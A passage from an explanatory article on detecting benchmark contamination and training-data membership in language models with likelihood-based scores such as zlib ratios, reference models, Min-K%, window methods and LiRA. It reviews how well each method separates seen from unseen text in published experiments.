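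The simplest adjustment is to divide the summed NLL by the number of tokens. This assumes a baseline proportional to length and requires nothing beyond the NLL. But it can overcorrect. For example, splitting "Crimean" into two tokens lowered the average NLL without making the word easier to predict. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) describes this effect in a test of subject-verb agreement, where two-token singular verbs always had a higher average log-probability than their one-token plurals after the early stages of training.

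Length-averaging does nothing about repetitive text, which is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. An early remedy divides by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program that is good at shrinking repetition:

$$\text{zlib score}(x)=\frac{\text{average NLL per token}}{\text{compressed size of }x}$$

The zlib score needs no second language model. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) used it to search for memorized passages in text generated by the largest GPT-2 model. The researchers generated 200,000 samples, ranked them by several scores, and checked 100 high-ranking samples per score against the web and the training data. Only 9 of the 100 samples chosen by ordinary perplexity were memorized, compared with 59 of the 100 chosen by the zlib score. Many of the other samples chosen by perplexity repeated a phrase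 such as "I love you" over and over.

Compressed size is a crude estimate of difficulty, however. A common phrase that occurs only once in a text does not compress well, although it is easy for any language model to predict. The memorized samples found with the zlib score were often widely copied text, such as news headlines and software licences. The formula also distorts scores when texts differ in length. Average NLL doesn't grow with length but compressed size does, so a text twice as long gets roughly half the score, even if it is equally predictable. This did not matter for the GPT-2 samples, which all had 256 tokens. But *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) gives the same formula in a comparison where texts could have up to 2,048 tokens. Dividing the summed NLL by the compressed size would avoid the problem.

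The GPT-2 study also tried dividing a text's perplexity by the perplexity of the same text in lower case. This found headlines and error logs, which have unusual capitalization. Lowercasing changes little in a word problem that has capitals only at the start of sentences and in names, so the ratio gives little evidence of whether the problem was memorized.

### A second model as the baseline

A reference model can recognize many kinds of easy text that a compression program can't. The score is the log-likelihood ratio between the two models, with its sign reversed:

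$$\text{score}(x)=\text{NLL}_{\text{tested}}(x)-\text{NLL}_{\text{ref}}(x)=-\log\frac{p_{\text{tested}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Stock phrases, counting and familiar formats lower the NLL under both the target model and the reference model, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of their effect. The ideal reference model would have had the same training without the item. Evaluators usually have to use a smaller model from the same family or a model from another developer, and either can distort the result. The smaller model was probably trained on the item too, so subtracting its NLL removes part of the memorization effect. Another developer's model may also have been trained on a popular benchmark, or may simply be worse at arithmetic. If the two models have different tokenizers, the comparison should use summed NLL or average NLL per character.

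Mattern and colleagues measured how much the reference model's training data matters. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on 60,000 news summaries and set each test's false-positive rate to 1%. Raw NLL identified 3.5% of the training summaries. Using the original GPT-2 as the reference raised this to 4.2%, and reference models trained on other news collections or categories reached 4.8% to 4.9%. A reference model trained on different summaries from the same source and categories reached 18.9%. It did better because fine-tuning makes even unseen texts of the same kind easier to predict, and only this reference model had learned the same style.

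These 2023 results come from a model with 117 million parameters. Zhang, Liu and Wei ran a newer test with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, the AUROC was 0.80 without a reference model and 0.82 or 0.83 with one that had no instruction training. Models from the unrelated Qwen and Llama families worked about as well as the Olmo model before fine-tuning. With 100,000 examples, a reference model raised the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.73. But with the full 2.15 million examples, using the Olmo model before fine-tuning as the reference added at most 0.02 to the average AUROC of any score. The two studies are compatible because general-purpose models correct for general difficulty about equally well, but none of those in the Olmo test had learned the style of the fine-tuning data from text that excluded the members.

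A table of word frequencies can serve as a simple reference model. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) divides each token's predicted probability by its frequency in a separate collection of text, so that common words do not count as evidence of training. These frequencies don't depend on context, though, so "War" has the same reference probability after "Crimean" as anywhere else.

### Reworded neighbours

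Mattern and colleagues proposed their neighbour method as a way to avoid the reference model. It compares the text with slightly altered versions of itself under the same model:

$$\text{score}(x)=\text{NLL}(x)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{NLL}(\tilde{x}_j)$$

The m neighbours, written x̃, each differ from the original by one word. The method assumes that a model not trained on the original would assign it about the same likelihood as its neighbours. Comparing the original with its neighbours controls for subject, style and length, which are almost the same in all versions.

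The replacement words came from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. Hiding the original word would have allowed replacements that fit the sentence but reverse its meaning, such as "bad" for "great" in "The movie was great." The researchers therefore left the original word in place and partly scrambled BERT's internal representation of it. With 100 neighbours per text, the method caught 8.3% of the news summaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, which was better than the result with any reference model except the one trained on the same kind of summaries.

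The estimate can be wrong in either direction. Writers usually choose their words with some care, so replacements can be slightly awkward, which raises the neighbours' NLL and makes an unseen text look memorized. But training on a text also makes its near-copies more predictable, as Carlini and colleagues saw with numbers that differed from theirs by a digit or two. This lowers the estimated baseline and hides part of the effect. Text written by a language model is another problem. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* that DetectGPT, a tool for recognizing machine-written text, uses the same comparison. A benchmark question written by the tested model could therefore look memorized even if it was not in the training data.

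### The least probable tokens

Shi and colleagues dropped the separate estimate altogether. Their score, Min-K%, averages only the least probable k% of a text's tokens. If S is the set of those tokens,

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Higher values, which are closer to zero, suggest more strongly that a text was in the training data. The score is meant to reduce the effect of the many easy tokens that dilute an ordinary average. Shi and colleagues reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability, and that a text from the training data is less likely to contain such words. In effect, they assumed that the baseline for the hardest words is roughly constant across texts. They chose k = 20 after trying values from 10 to 50 on one LLaMA model.

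The method became popular because it needs only the tested model's token probabilities. In the original experiments, its average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. However, the members were old Wikipedia pages and the non-members were newer ones, so differences in subject could have contributed to these results. The assumption of a constant baseline fails for an unseen text made up only of common words, because it has no surprising tokens. It also fails for a memorized problem that contains one name the model never learned, since that name would supply half of the score in a ten-token question.

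### Short windows

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, argue that averages are also unreliable because a few terms that occur throughout the fine-tuning data could outweigh the effect of membership. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 educational texts, then compared its NLL with the original model's, token by token. Fine-tuning lowered the average NLL by 0.393 nats per token for members and 0.331 for non-members, a difference of 0.062, so most of the improvement was unrelated to membership. The largest improvements were on those recurring terms, and these improvements were almost equally common in both groups.

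The groups differed most visibly among the tokens that fine-tuning had made *less* predictable. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model shifts probability toward the vocabulary of its new data and away from other words, but that words in texts it trained on lose less. Averaging or looking for the largest improvement would miss this difference.

Their method slides a short window along the text and records only which model has the lower NLL in each position. For windows of w tokens in a text of n tokens,

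$$T(w)=\frac{\text{number of windows in which NLL}_{\text{ref}}>\text{NLL}_{\text{tested}}}{n-w+1}$$

The final score is the average of T(w) over several window sizes, with more small sizes than large ones. A higher score suggests that the text is more likely to be a member of the training data. Windows of about 3 to 10 tokens worked best in the analysis, because single tokens are too noisy and long windows are likely to include an extreme value. Across eleven datasets, the method's average AUROC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest of thirteen other methods. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 14.6% of members, while the best alternative detected 5.2%.

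The window method seems to help by limiting the influence of extreme values rather than by detecting memorized phrases, since large improvements were scattered almost at random through the texts of both members and non-members. It could therefore miss a test item if the model has memorized only a short answer at the end of a long question, because few windows contain the answer and the method ignores how large the improvement is. The method also needs a suitable reference model, preferably the one from which fine-tuning started. Chen and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuned models and left pretraining to future work.

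### Four scores on two sentences

The invented values below show how these choices can change a ranking. The tested model was fine-tuned on texts that often mention the Crimean War. These texts include the sentence "Marta pays her rent in cash every Friday." but not "She wrote a history of the Crimean War." The NLLs, in nats, are for the last five tokens of each sentence.

| Tokens scored | Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
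|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of / the / Crimean / War / . | tested | 0.69 | 0.11 | 3.91 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| | reference | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.90 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| in / cash / every / Friday / . | tested | 1.10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| | reference | 1.40 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 1.70 | 0.30 |

Min-K% uses 20% of the five tokens, which is one token, so the score depends only on "Crimean" in one sentence and "every" in the other. The windows here are two tokens long.

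| Score | Crimean War (unseen) | Rent (seen) | More member-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NLL | 1.00 | 1.14 | Crimean War |
| Average NLL minus reference | −0.57 | −0.24 | Crimean War |
| Min-K%, k = 20 | −3.91 | −2.00 | Rent |
| Windows favouring the tested model | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Rent |

The reference model makes the wrong answer look more convincing, because "Crimean" became much easier to predict even though the model did not train on this sentence. The window score limits this error to the two windows that contain the word. Min-K% also ranks the sentences correctly, but for the poor reason that "Crimean" is a rare word. If the unseen sentence had been about the weather, Min-K% could have ranked them incorrectly.

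### The model's own uncertainty as the baseline

A probability of 20% can be high or low, depending on the alternatives. Min-K%++, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, introduced, adjusts for this by standardizing each token's log-probability:

$$z_i=\frac{\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here x_{<i} is the sequence of preceding tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's predictions at that position. Computing μ and σ requires the model's full set of next-token probabilities, not only those of the true tokens. The final score is the average of the lowest k% of the z values.

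Suppose there are ten possible tokens and the true one has a probability of 0.2. NLL and Min-K% treat this token the same however the other nine share the remaining probability, but its z value depends on the split. If the nine share it equally, the true token is the most likely and z is 2.0. If one of them has a probability of 0.72 and the other eight have 0.01 each, z is about −0.6.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues justify Min-K%++ with a mathematical argument that training tends to turn training examples into local peaks of probability. The argument applies to continuous data and extends to words only by analogy. They checked it by altering single pixels in an image model's training pictures. In a test on Wikipedia pages, the AUROC rose from 0.68 with raw log-probabilities to 0.77 with the mean adjustment alone and 0.85 with both parts of the adjustment. Min-K%++ was also the best of twelve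 scores in the *WildTrace* comparison, where members and non-members came from the same sources, but its average AUROC was only 0.529.

Newer methods mostly vary the existing adjustments. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses the gap between the true token and the model's top prediction, with windows of 3 or 6 tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) still includes perplexity, zlib, a reference model, Min-K% and Min-K%++ among its comparisons.

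The mean μ in Min-K%++ is the model's entropy at that position with the sign reversed. Entropy is the NLL that the model would have on average if the next token were drawn from its own predictions. In bits,

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<i})\log_2 p(v\mid x_{<i})$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that when a model generates a long text, the text's average NLL almost certainly ends up close to its average entropy. Text from elsewhere need not behave this way. Under Llama 3.1 8B, a *Harper's Magazine* article had an average NLL several standard deviations above its entropy.

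An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* had an average entropy of about 0.11 bits per token, and its average NLL was several standard deviations below that. An average NLL below 0.11 bits means the true tokens had a geometric mean probability above 92%. In nats, 0.11 bits is about 0.08, roughly half the 0.14 nats per token that corresponds to the extraction threshold of Cooper and colleagues. Memorization is by far the most plausible explanation for an NLL this low on a long passage of distinctive prose.

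Mudireddy and colleagues also suggest that a long excerpt from a human-written book was almost certainly in the training data if its NLL is below its entropy. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it concerns text that the model generated. Any text that always follows the model's first choice, such as a list of numbers that the model can continue by counting, has an NLL no higher than its entropy. Entropy is also a poor substitute for the baseline because memorization lowers it too. The NLL of the *Alice* passage could be at most 0.11 bits below its entropy, even if training had lowered the NLL by several bits, so the very low entropy is better evidence of memorization than the gap.

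The theorem supplies a cut-off for recognizing a model's own output, but to detect training data, evaluators normally have to choose a cut-off using examples known to be in or outside the training set. Zhang, Liu and Wei tested how much these labelled examples matter, using programming tasks and the model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Average accuracy was 72% with cut-offs chosen on other programming tasks, 67% to 69% with cut-offs from other subjects, and 60% to 64% without labelled examples.

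### Screening whole benchmarks

Averaging over a whole benchmark reduces the noise in individual scores, but the average still has to be compared with a baseline. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) uses two sets of texts as baselines, the first from material the model had probably trained on and the second published after the model's release. Both sets come from the same source as the benchmark and have a similar format and length. The paper treats a benchmark average NLL closer to that of the first set as evidence of memorization.

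Li applied the method to GPT-3 and three LLaMA models. The comparison texts for three reading-comprehension benchmarks based on Wikipedia (SQuAD, QuAC and BoolQ) were Wikipedia articles from the training period and articles created in June and July 2023. All four models showed signs of memorization, though the smallest showed less. The results were similar for XSum, a benchmark of BBC news summaries. For a selection of quizzes from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, perplexity had no clear relationship with the quiz's date.

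The Wikipedia results don't show that the models had seen the tests. Li scored only the passages, not the questions or answers, and a model could have learned the passages from Wikipedia. On XSum, the largest LLaMA model had lower perplexity than on the texts it had supposedly memorized, so the two baselines were not the upper and lower limits of the possible scores. The benchmark and the comparison texts must have differed in some other way, such as how easy they were to predict or how often they occurred in the training data.

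*Skywork* (2023), a technical report on a Chinese-English model, compares the average loss of 14 models on GSM8K's training problems, its test problems and imitations newly written by GPT-4. The training problems were published for developers to use, so a low loss on them is not evidence of cheating. A lower loss on the test problems than on the imitations is more suspicious.

| Model | Training problems | Test problems | Imitations | Test minus imitations |
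|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 | −0.11 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 | −0.51 |

Qwen-14B had apparently trained heavily on the training problems or something similar. Its smaller gap on the test problems could have the same cause, because learning GSM8K's style would help more with the real test problems than with GPT-4's imitations. That explanation is less convincing for Aquila2-34B, whose gap was almost five times as large although its loss on the training problems was about the same. The imitations were also an imperfect control, because they were slightly easier than the real problems for the LLaMA models, which showed no sign of having trained on GSM8K.

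*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) refined the design by giving each split its own three reference versions and scoring only the solutions. Aquila2-34B again stood out, with a perplexity of 2.04 on the original test solutions and 3.01 on the references.

All of these models are now obsolete, and recent work relies less on NLL to screen benchmarks. Some researchers compare accuracy on old and newly written problems, as the GSM1k study did. Others look for verbatim recall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) notes that a low loss does not necessarily mean memorization, and describes a test of four base models, which have had no later training as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it keep writing after its answer, and checked whether it produced other items from the same test. A match had to include the complete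 question and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test items this way, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%.

Such a match is much stronger evidence than a low average NLL, but the absence of matches is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean, since a model can memorize text that it is very unlikely to output. All four models exactly reproduced 12% to 15% of WinoGrande, but the researchers did not treat these matches as signs of leakage. WinoGrande is built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can produce the second sentence of a pair by slightly changing the first.

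## How well does it separate seen from unseen text when the truth is known?

Every available estimate of an item's baseline predictability can be wrong. To find out how much this matters, researchers test the scores on texts they already know were or were not in the training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so the first such tests of large models used dates to infer which texts were in it.

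### Older texts against newer ones

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a set of snippets from Wikipedia pages. Its members come from pages about events before 2017, and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onwards. A model trained between those dates has probably seen the members, since most developers train on Wikipedia, and can't have seen the non-members. Min-K%++ appeared to do well on WikiMIA, with an AUROC of 0.839, and found 43.2% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

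Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well they could classify snippets in such test sets without using a language model's predictions. Their simplest "blind" classifier looks for dates in a snippet and labels it a member if the latest one is before 2023. It found 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a false-positive rate of 5%, more than Min-K%++ found. A second classifier used only the words in a snippet, not their order. After training on 80% of the labelled snippets, it found 94.7% of the members among the rest.

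A classifier that never queries the model can only use differences between the texts, which in WikiMIA are mostly the date and the topics that go with it. NLL is also affected by these differences. A model trained in 2021 has processed many pages about the politicians, athletes and disasters of 2016 and none about the events of 2023. It will therefore predict the names in a snippet about 2016 better than those in a snippet about 2023, even if it never trained on the 2016 page.

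The blind classifiers show only that date and topic could account for the published results. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They tested the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The members were Wikipedia articles from the Pile. Plain NLL had an AUROC of 0.516 when the non-members were Wikipedia articles that the Pile's creators had set aside as test data, and 0.680 when they were articles created from August 2023 onwards. Subtracting a reference model's NLL didn't remove the problem, as the AUROC still rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The model and the source of the members were the same in both comparisons, so the improvement must have come from the choice of non-members.

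Das and colleagues found similar problems in seven other test sets, one of which consists of images and captions.

| Test set | Measure | Best published result | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
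| arXiv, one month against the next | members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind classifiers did better on every test set, but on three of them the margin was very small. Duan and colleagues built two of those three, the "temporal" sets, to demonstrate the effect of dates.

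Some of the other test sets came from researchers who knew about the problem and tried to avoid it. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* used only books first published between 1850 and 1910 for its Project Gutenberg set. The members were books added to the website before February 2019, and the non-members were added later. But the website had changed the standard text at the front of its books, for example by replacing links ending in ".htm" with links ending in ".html". A classifier that looked for such details in the first 1,000 characters found 55.1% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even without the formatting, the words of the books were enough to find 16.6%.

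The narrowest comparison used scientific papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a phrase connected with a conference deadline. But the blind classifier found only 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so shortening the time gap removed most of the difference between the two groups.

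### Random splits

Researchers can avoid these differences by choosing at random which texts the model trains on. The Pile is useful for this because its creators set some of it aside as a test set. Duan and colleagues took members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion, removed further duplicates, and cut each text to at most 200 words. They then tested five scores on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters.

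For the largest model and a sample from the whole Pile, plain NLL had an AUROC of 0.513, barely better than guessing. The zlib score reached 0.515, Min-K% 0.521 and the neighbour method 0.511. Subtracting the NLL of a reference model worked best, at 0.558. Detection tended to be slightly easier on larger models, and removing duplicates from the training data made it harder.

Code from GitHub was the exception. Plain NLL had an AUROC of 0.678 on it for the largest model, and no other source exceeded 0.6 with any score.

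*CheckMIABench* (2026) repeated this kind of test on a more thoroughly cleaned split of the Pile. It also added a blind check, which used three types of classifier, trained on thousands of labelled texts, to test whether members and non-members differed in wording. On this split, plain NLL had an AUROC between 0.506 and 0.513 for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. No score was significantly better than guessing at any of these sizes.

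One explanation is that a single text has little effect on a model that trains on hundreds of billions of tokens and processes most of them about once. Duan and colleagues tested this on saved versions of the Pythia models, taking members from the last 100 training steps before each save. In general, detection was near chance at the start, improved quickly over the next few thousand steps and then steadily worsened as the model processed more data. They also tested models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of passes over the same text, and AUROC rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

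The other explanation is that many non-members aren't entirely unseen. Duan and colleagues found that non-members from Wikipedia and scientific papers share, on average, over 30% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. A 200-word text contains 194 overlapping seven-word sequences, so at 30% the model has trained on about 58 of them. These may be quotations, standard phrases or passages that two articles share. Training on them lowers the non-member's NLL too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

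To test this, the researchers kept only the non-members with an overlap of at most 20%. The AUROC of plain NLL on the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.516 to 0.666 for Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 for biomedical papers. The model and its NLL on the members were unchanged, so the increase doesn't mean that the test became better at detecting memorization. Selecting the non-members that least resemble the training data brings back the kind of difference that made WikiMIA misleading, and Duan and colleagues warn other researchers against building test sets this way. The newer Wikipedia articles had an average overlap of only 13.9%, which probably explains part of their effect.

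Overlap can't explain all of the variation between sources. GitHub had an average overlap of 76.9%, the highest that Duan and colleagues report, but its seen and unseen text were the easiest to separate. Automatically generated mathematics problems had nearly as much overlap, at 72.8%, and an AUROC slightly below 0.5.

Membership, strictly defined, also excludes near-copies of training text. Duan and colleagues altered members by replacing about 5% of their tokens with words of similar meaning, then applied a cut-off on plain NLL that flagged 10% of genuine non-members. It flagged only 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts and 2.5% of the altered scientific papers. The model had trained on nearly everything in these texts, yet they were flagged less often than texts it had never seen. This is presumably in part because automatic replacements can be awkward, a problem that also affects the neighbour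 method.

### Retraining thousands of models

Poor results on random splits could mean that the scores are too crude or that there is little to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), using a method that takes far too much compute for ordinary use. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on web text.

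The method is called LiRA, for likelihood ratio attack. For each test, the researchers trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts. A given text was therefore in the training data of about 64 reference models and missing from that of the other 64. This gives two sets of NLL values for the text, one from models that trained on it and one from models that didn't. LiRA fits a bell curve to each set and compares the heights of the two curves at the tested model's own NLL:

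$$\text{LiRA}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(\text{NLL}(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\text{NLL}(x))}$$

Suppose a text has a mean NLL of 2.40 nats per token under the models that trained on it and 2.50 under the others, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the tested model's NLL is 2.38, the likelihood ratio is about 2, meaning this value is about twice as likely for a model that trained on the text as for one that didn't. The gap of 0.10 between the means is the average memorization effect. The standard deviation reflects how much the NLL varies between models for other reasons, such as the rest of the training data and its order. LiRA estimates the baseline for each text well, but it can't remove this variation from the one model it is testing.

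Hayes and colleagues first trained each model for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of compute. The AUROC was below 0.7 at every model size.

| Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

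These values are clearly better than guessing, so training on a text once leaves a detectable but small trace. If every text had the same gap and standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.70 would correspond to a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling their number from 128 to 256 improved the AUROC by only 0.2%.

Seen text was much easier to separate from unseen text when the model had trained on it more than once. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUROC of 0.620 after one pass through its training data. The same kind of model had an AUROC of 0.744 after two passes through half the data, which kept the total number of training tokens the same. The effect was even stronger with a small dataset of about 524,000 texts, where the AUROC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.604 after the first pass to 0.864 after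 the second, 0.944 after the third, and close to 1 after 13.

However, training for one pass doesn't always keep the AUROC below 0.7. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.753 after a single pass through about a million texts, far fewer than the rule recommends. The 0.7 limit therefore describes only typical training conditions.

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker methods could achieve in this setting. This is reasonable as a practical guide, because an outside evaluator with only the finished model and perhaps one imperfect reference model has much less information about a text's baseline than LiRA uses, and should usually do worse. It isn't a mathematical bound, because LiRA used only the average NLL of each text, and the individual token probabilities could contain more information. The results also come from models with at most about a billion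 parameters. With the amount of training data fixed, seen and unseen text were easier to separate in larger models, but today's large models also train on far more data, and the experiments don't show whether model size or data has the stronger effect at that scale.

For benchmark items, the more important limitation is that the bound applies to ordinary web pages. The texts in the experiment averaged about 400 tokens, and longer texts tended to be easier to detect, so a 60-token word problem would probably be harder. But a popular benchmark item may be on many web pages, while most of the pages in the experiment probably had few copies. Removing near-copies from the training data lowered the AUROC only from 0.683 to 0.680.

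Even the most confident judgments were often wrong. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts LiRA ranked as most likely to be members for the 140-million-parameter model were members, while a random 1,000 would have included about 500. The judgments were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test on different models that had all trained on a given text, the chance of identifying it correctly averaged 54%, with a typical standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

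### Test items inserted on purpose

The paired *Hubble* models of Wei, Godbole and colleagues come closer to the problem of contaminated benchmarks. The researchers randomly assigned each benchmark item a number of copies and inserted each copy whole between two ordinary documents. Items assigned 0 copies serve as non-members. They have the same source, format and age as the members, so a blind classifier has nothing to learn from. All the inserted text made up only 0.016% of the larger, 500-billion-token dataset, and the researchers found no loss of general ability.

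Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used the largest pair, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. To correct inflated test scores, they first had to measure how well various metrics detect the inserted items. They averaged NLL over all the tokens in the question and answer. They also tried subtracting the NLL of the twin model, which was trained the same way but without the inserted items.

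| Benchmark | Score | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | NLL | 0.532 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| | NLL minus twin | 0.529 | 0.741 | 0.974 |
| HellaSwag | NLL | 0.526 | 0.721 | 1.000 |
| | NLL minus twin | 0.599 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| PIQA | NLL | 0.560 | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| | NLL minus twin | 0.585 | 0.783 | 1.000 |
| PopQA | NLL | 0.553 | 0.720 | 0.997 |
| | NLL minus twin | 0.560 | 0.728 | 0.967 |

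The values are AUROCs. HellaSwag and PIQA test everyday reasoning, and PopQA tests factual knowledge. With a single copy, plain NLL is barely better than guessing on all four benchmarks. With 16 copies it gives useful but unreliable evidence, and with 64 or more it separates seen from unseen text almost perfectly. Min-K%++ did somewhat better on MMLU, scoring 0.563 with one copy and 0.789 with 16.

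The twin model is close to the ideal reference model that evaluators normally lack. It helped considerably on HellaSwag, but the AUROC for a single copy stayed below 0.6 on every benchmark. A better baseline alone would therefore not make single copies easy to detect. The effect of one copy is small compared with the differences that two training runs would have anyway.

On heavily repeated MMLU and PopQA items, subtracting the twin's NLL made detection slightly worse. A likely reason is that the model predicts almost every token of these items nearly perfectly, so their NLL is close to zero and the difference from the twin depends mainly on how hard the item was to begin with. An easy item's NLL can't fall by much. Plain NLL doesn't have this problem, because a value near zero is lower than the NLL of any unseen item.

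The exact numbers for intermediate repetition are less certain. In the original *Hubble* paper, Wei, Godbole and colleagues also tested plain NLL on MMLU with the same model and reported an AUROC of 0.529 for one copy, 0.628 for four, 0.857 for 16 and 1.0 for 64 or more. The later paper has similar figures for the fewest and the most copies, but 0.720 for 16. The two papers may not have scored exactly the same text for each item. Results for other material were similar. On passages from little-read books, for example, the AUROC was 0.539 for one copy, 0.732 for 16 and 0.996 for 64.

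The number of copies needed also depends on dataset size. In the *Hubble* experiments, an item with a given number of copies generally left a weaker trace in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. If only an item's frequency mattered, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens would be equivalent to 480 copies in 15 trillion, the amount Meta used for Llama 3. This is only a rough guide, because larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions and the largest *Hubble* model has 8 billion parameters.

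These experiments are probably the best available evidence about NLL and benchmark items, but they test an easy form of contamination because every copy was exact. Wei, Li and colleagues acknowledge that real training data can also contain altered versions of test items.

### NLL compared with the variety of a model's answers

An evaluator who can't obtain token probabilities might try to detect contamination from what the model writes. A method called CDD generates one answer to a question by always choosing the most probable token, and another 50 with some randomness. If an unusual number of the 50 are almost identical to the first, CDD treats the question as contaminated, on the theory that a model that has memorized an answer will keep repeating it.

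*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) compared CDD with perplexity on Pythia models of 70 million to 410 million parameters. Sela fine-tuned the models on problems from GSM8K, HumanEval (programming) and MATH (competition mathematics). For GSM8K, the fine-tuning data contained 300 ordinary problems plus 1, 5 or 10 copies of another 100 problems, and 100 further problems served as non-members. Some runs updated all the model's parameters, while others used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller number of new ones.

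The table gives the share of GSM8K problems that each method classified correctly for the 410-million-parameter model, after three passes through the data. Guessing would give 50%.

| Fine-tuning | Copies | Perplexity | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LoRA (0.19% of parameters) | 1 | 58% | 50% |
| | 10 | 78% | 51% |
| Large LoRA (5.9% of parameters) | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| | 10 | 100% | 92% |
| All parameters | 1 | 100% | 50% |
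| | 10 | 100% | 96% |

Perplexity detected contamination in many cases where CDD, which measures how much a model's answers vary, did not. With the small LoRA and 10 copies, for example, the model had learned to predict the repeated problems better but still wrote a different solution each time. This fits the earlier distinction between memorization and extraction. A negative result from CDD is therefore weak evidence against contamination, as is a failure to find verbatim matches.

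Sela counted perplexity as better than chance in 26 of 27 conditions across the three benchmarks, and CDD in seven. The criterion was somewhat lenient for perplexity, because the study set its cut-off at the optimal value and counted any accuracy above 55% as better than chance. With 100 members and 100 non-members, even a meaningless score would average about 54% accuracy if the evaluator chose the best cut-off after seeing the labels. For HumanEval, which had only 32 of each, the average would be around 57%. The weakest results for perplexity, including the 58% in the table, could therefore be mostly luck, though the stronger ones could not.

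The 100% accuracy with a single copy is compatible with the *Hubble* results because the conditions were very different. Sela's models made three passes through a few hundred problems at the end of their training, whereas a single copy in *Hubble* was one short text among 500 billion tokens. NLL can detect recent fine-tuning on a small dataset very well and still fail to detect the same item in pretraining data.

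### When the model saw only a few of the items

Most of these experiments used equal or similar numbers of members and non-members, but in a real benchmark the seen items may be a small minority. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, of which the model trained on 25, and a test finds 10% of seen items at a false-positive rate of 1%. On average it will produce

$$25\times 0.10=2.5\ \text{true flags}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 475\times 0.01=4.75\ \text{false flags}$$

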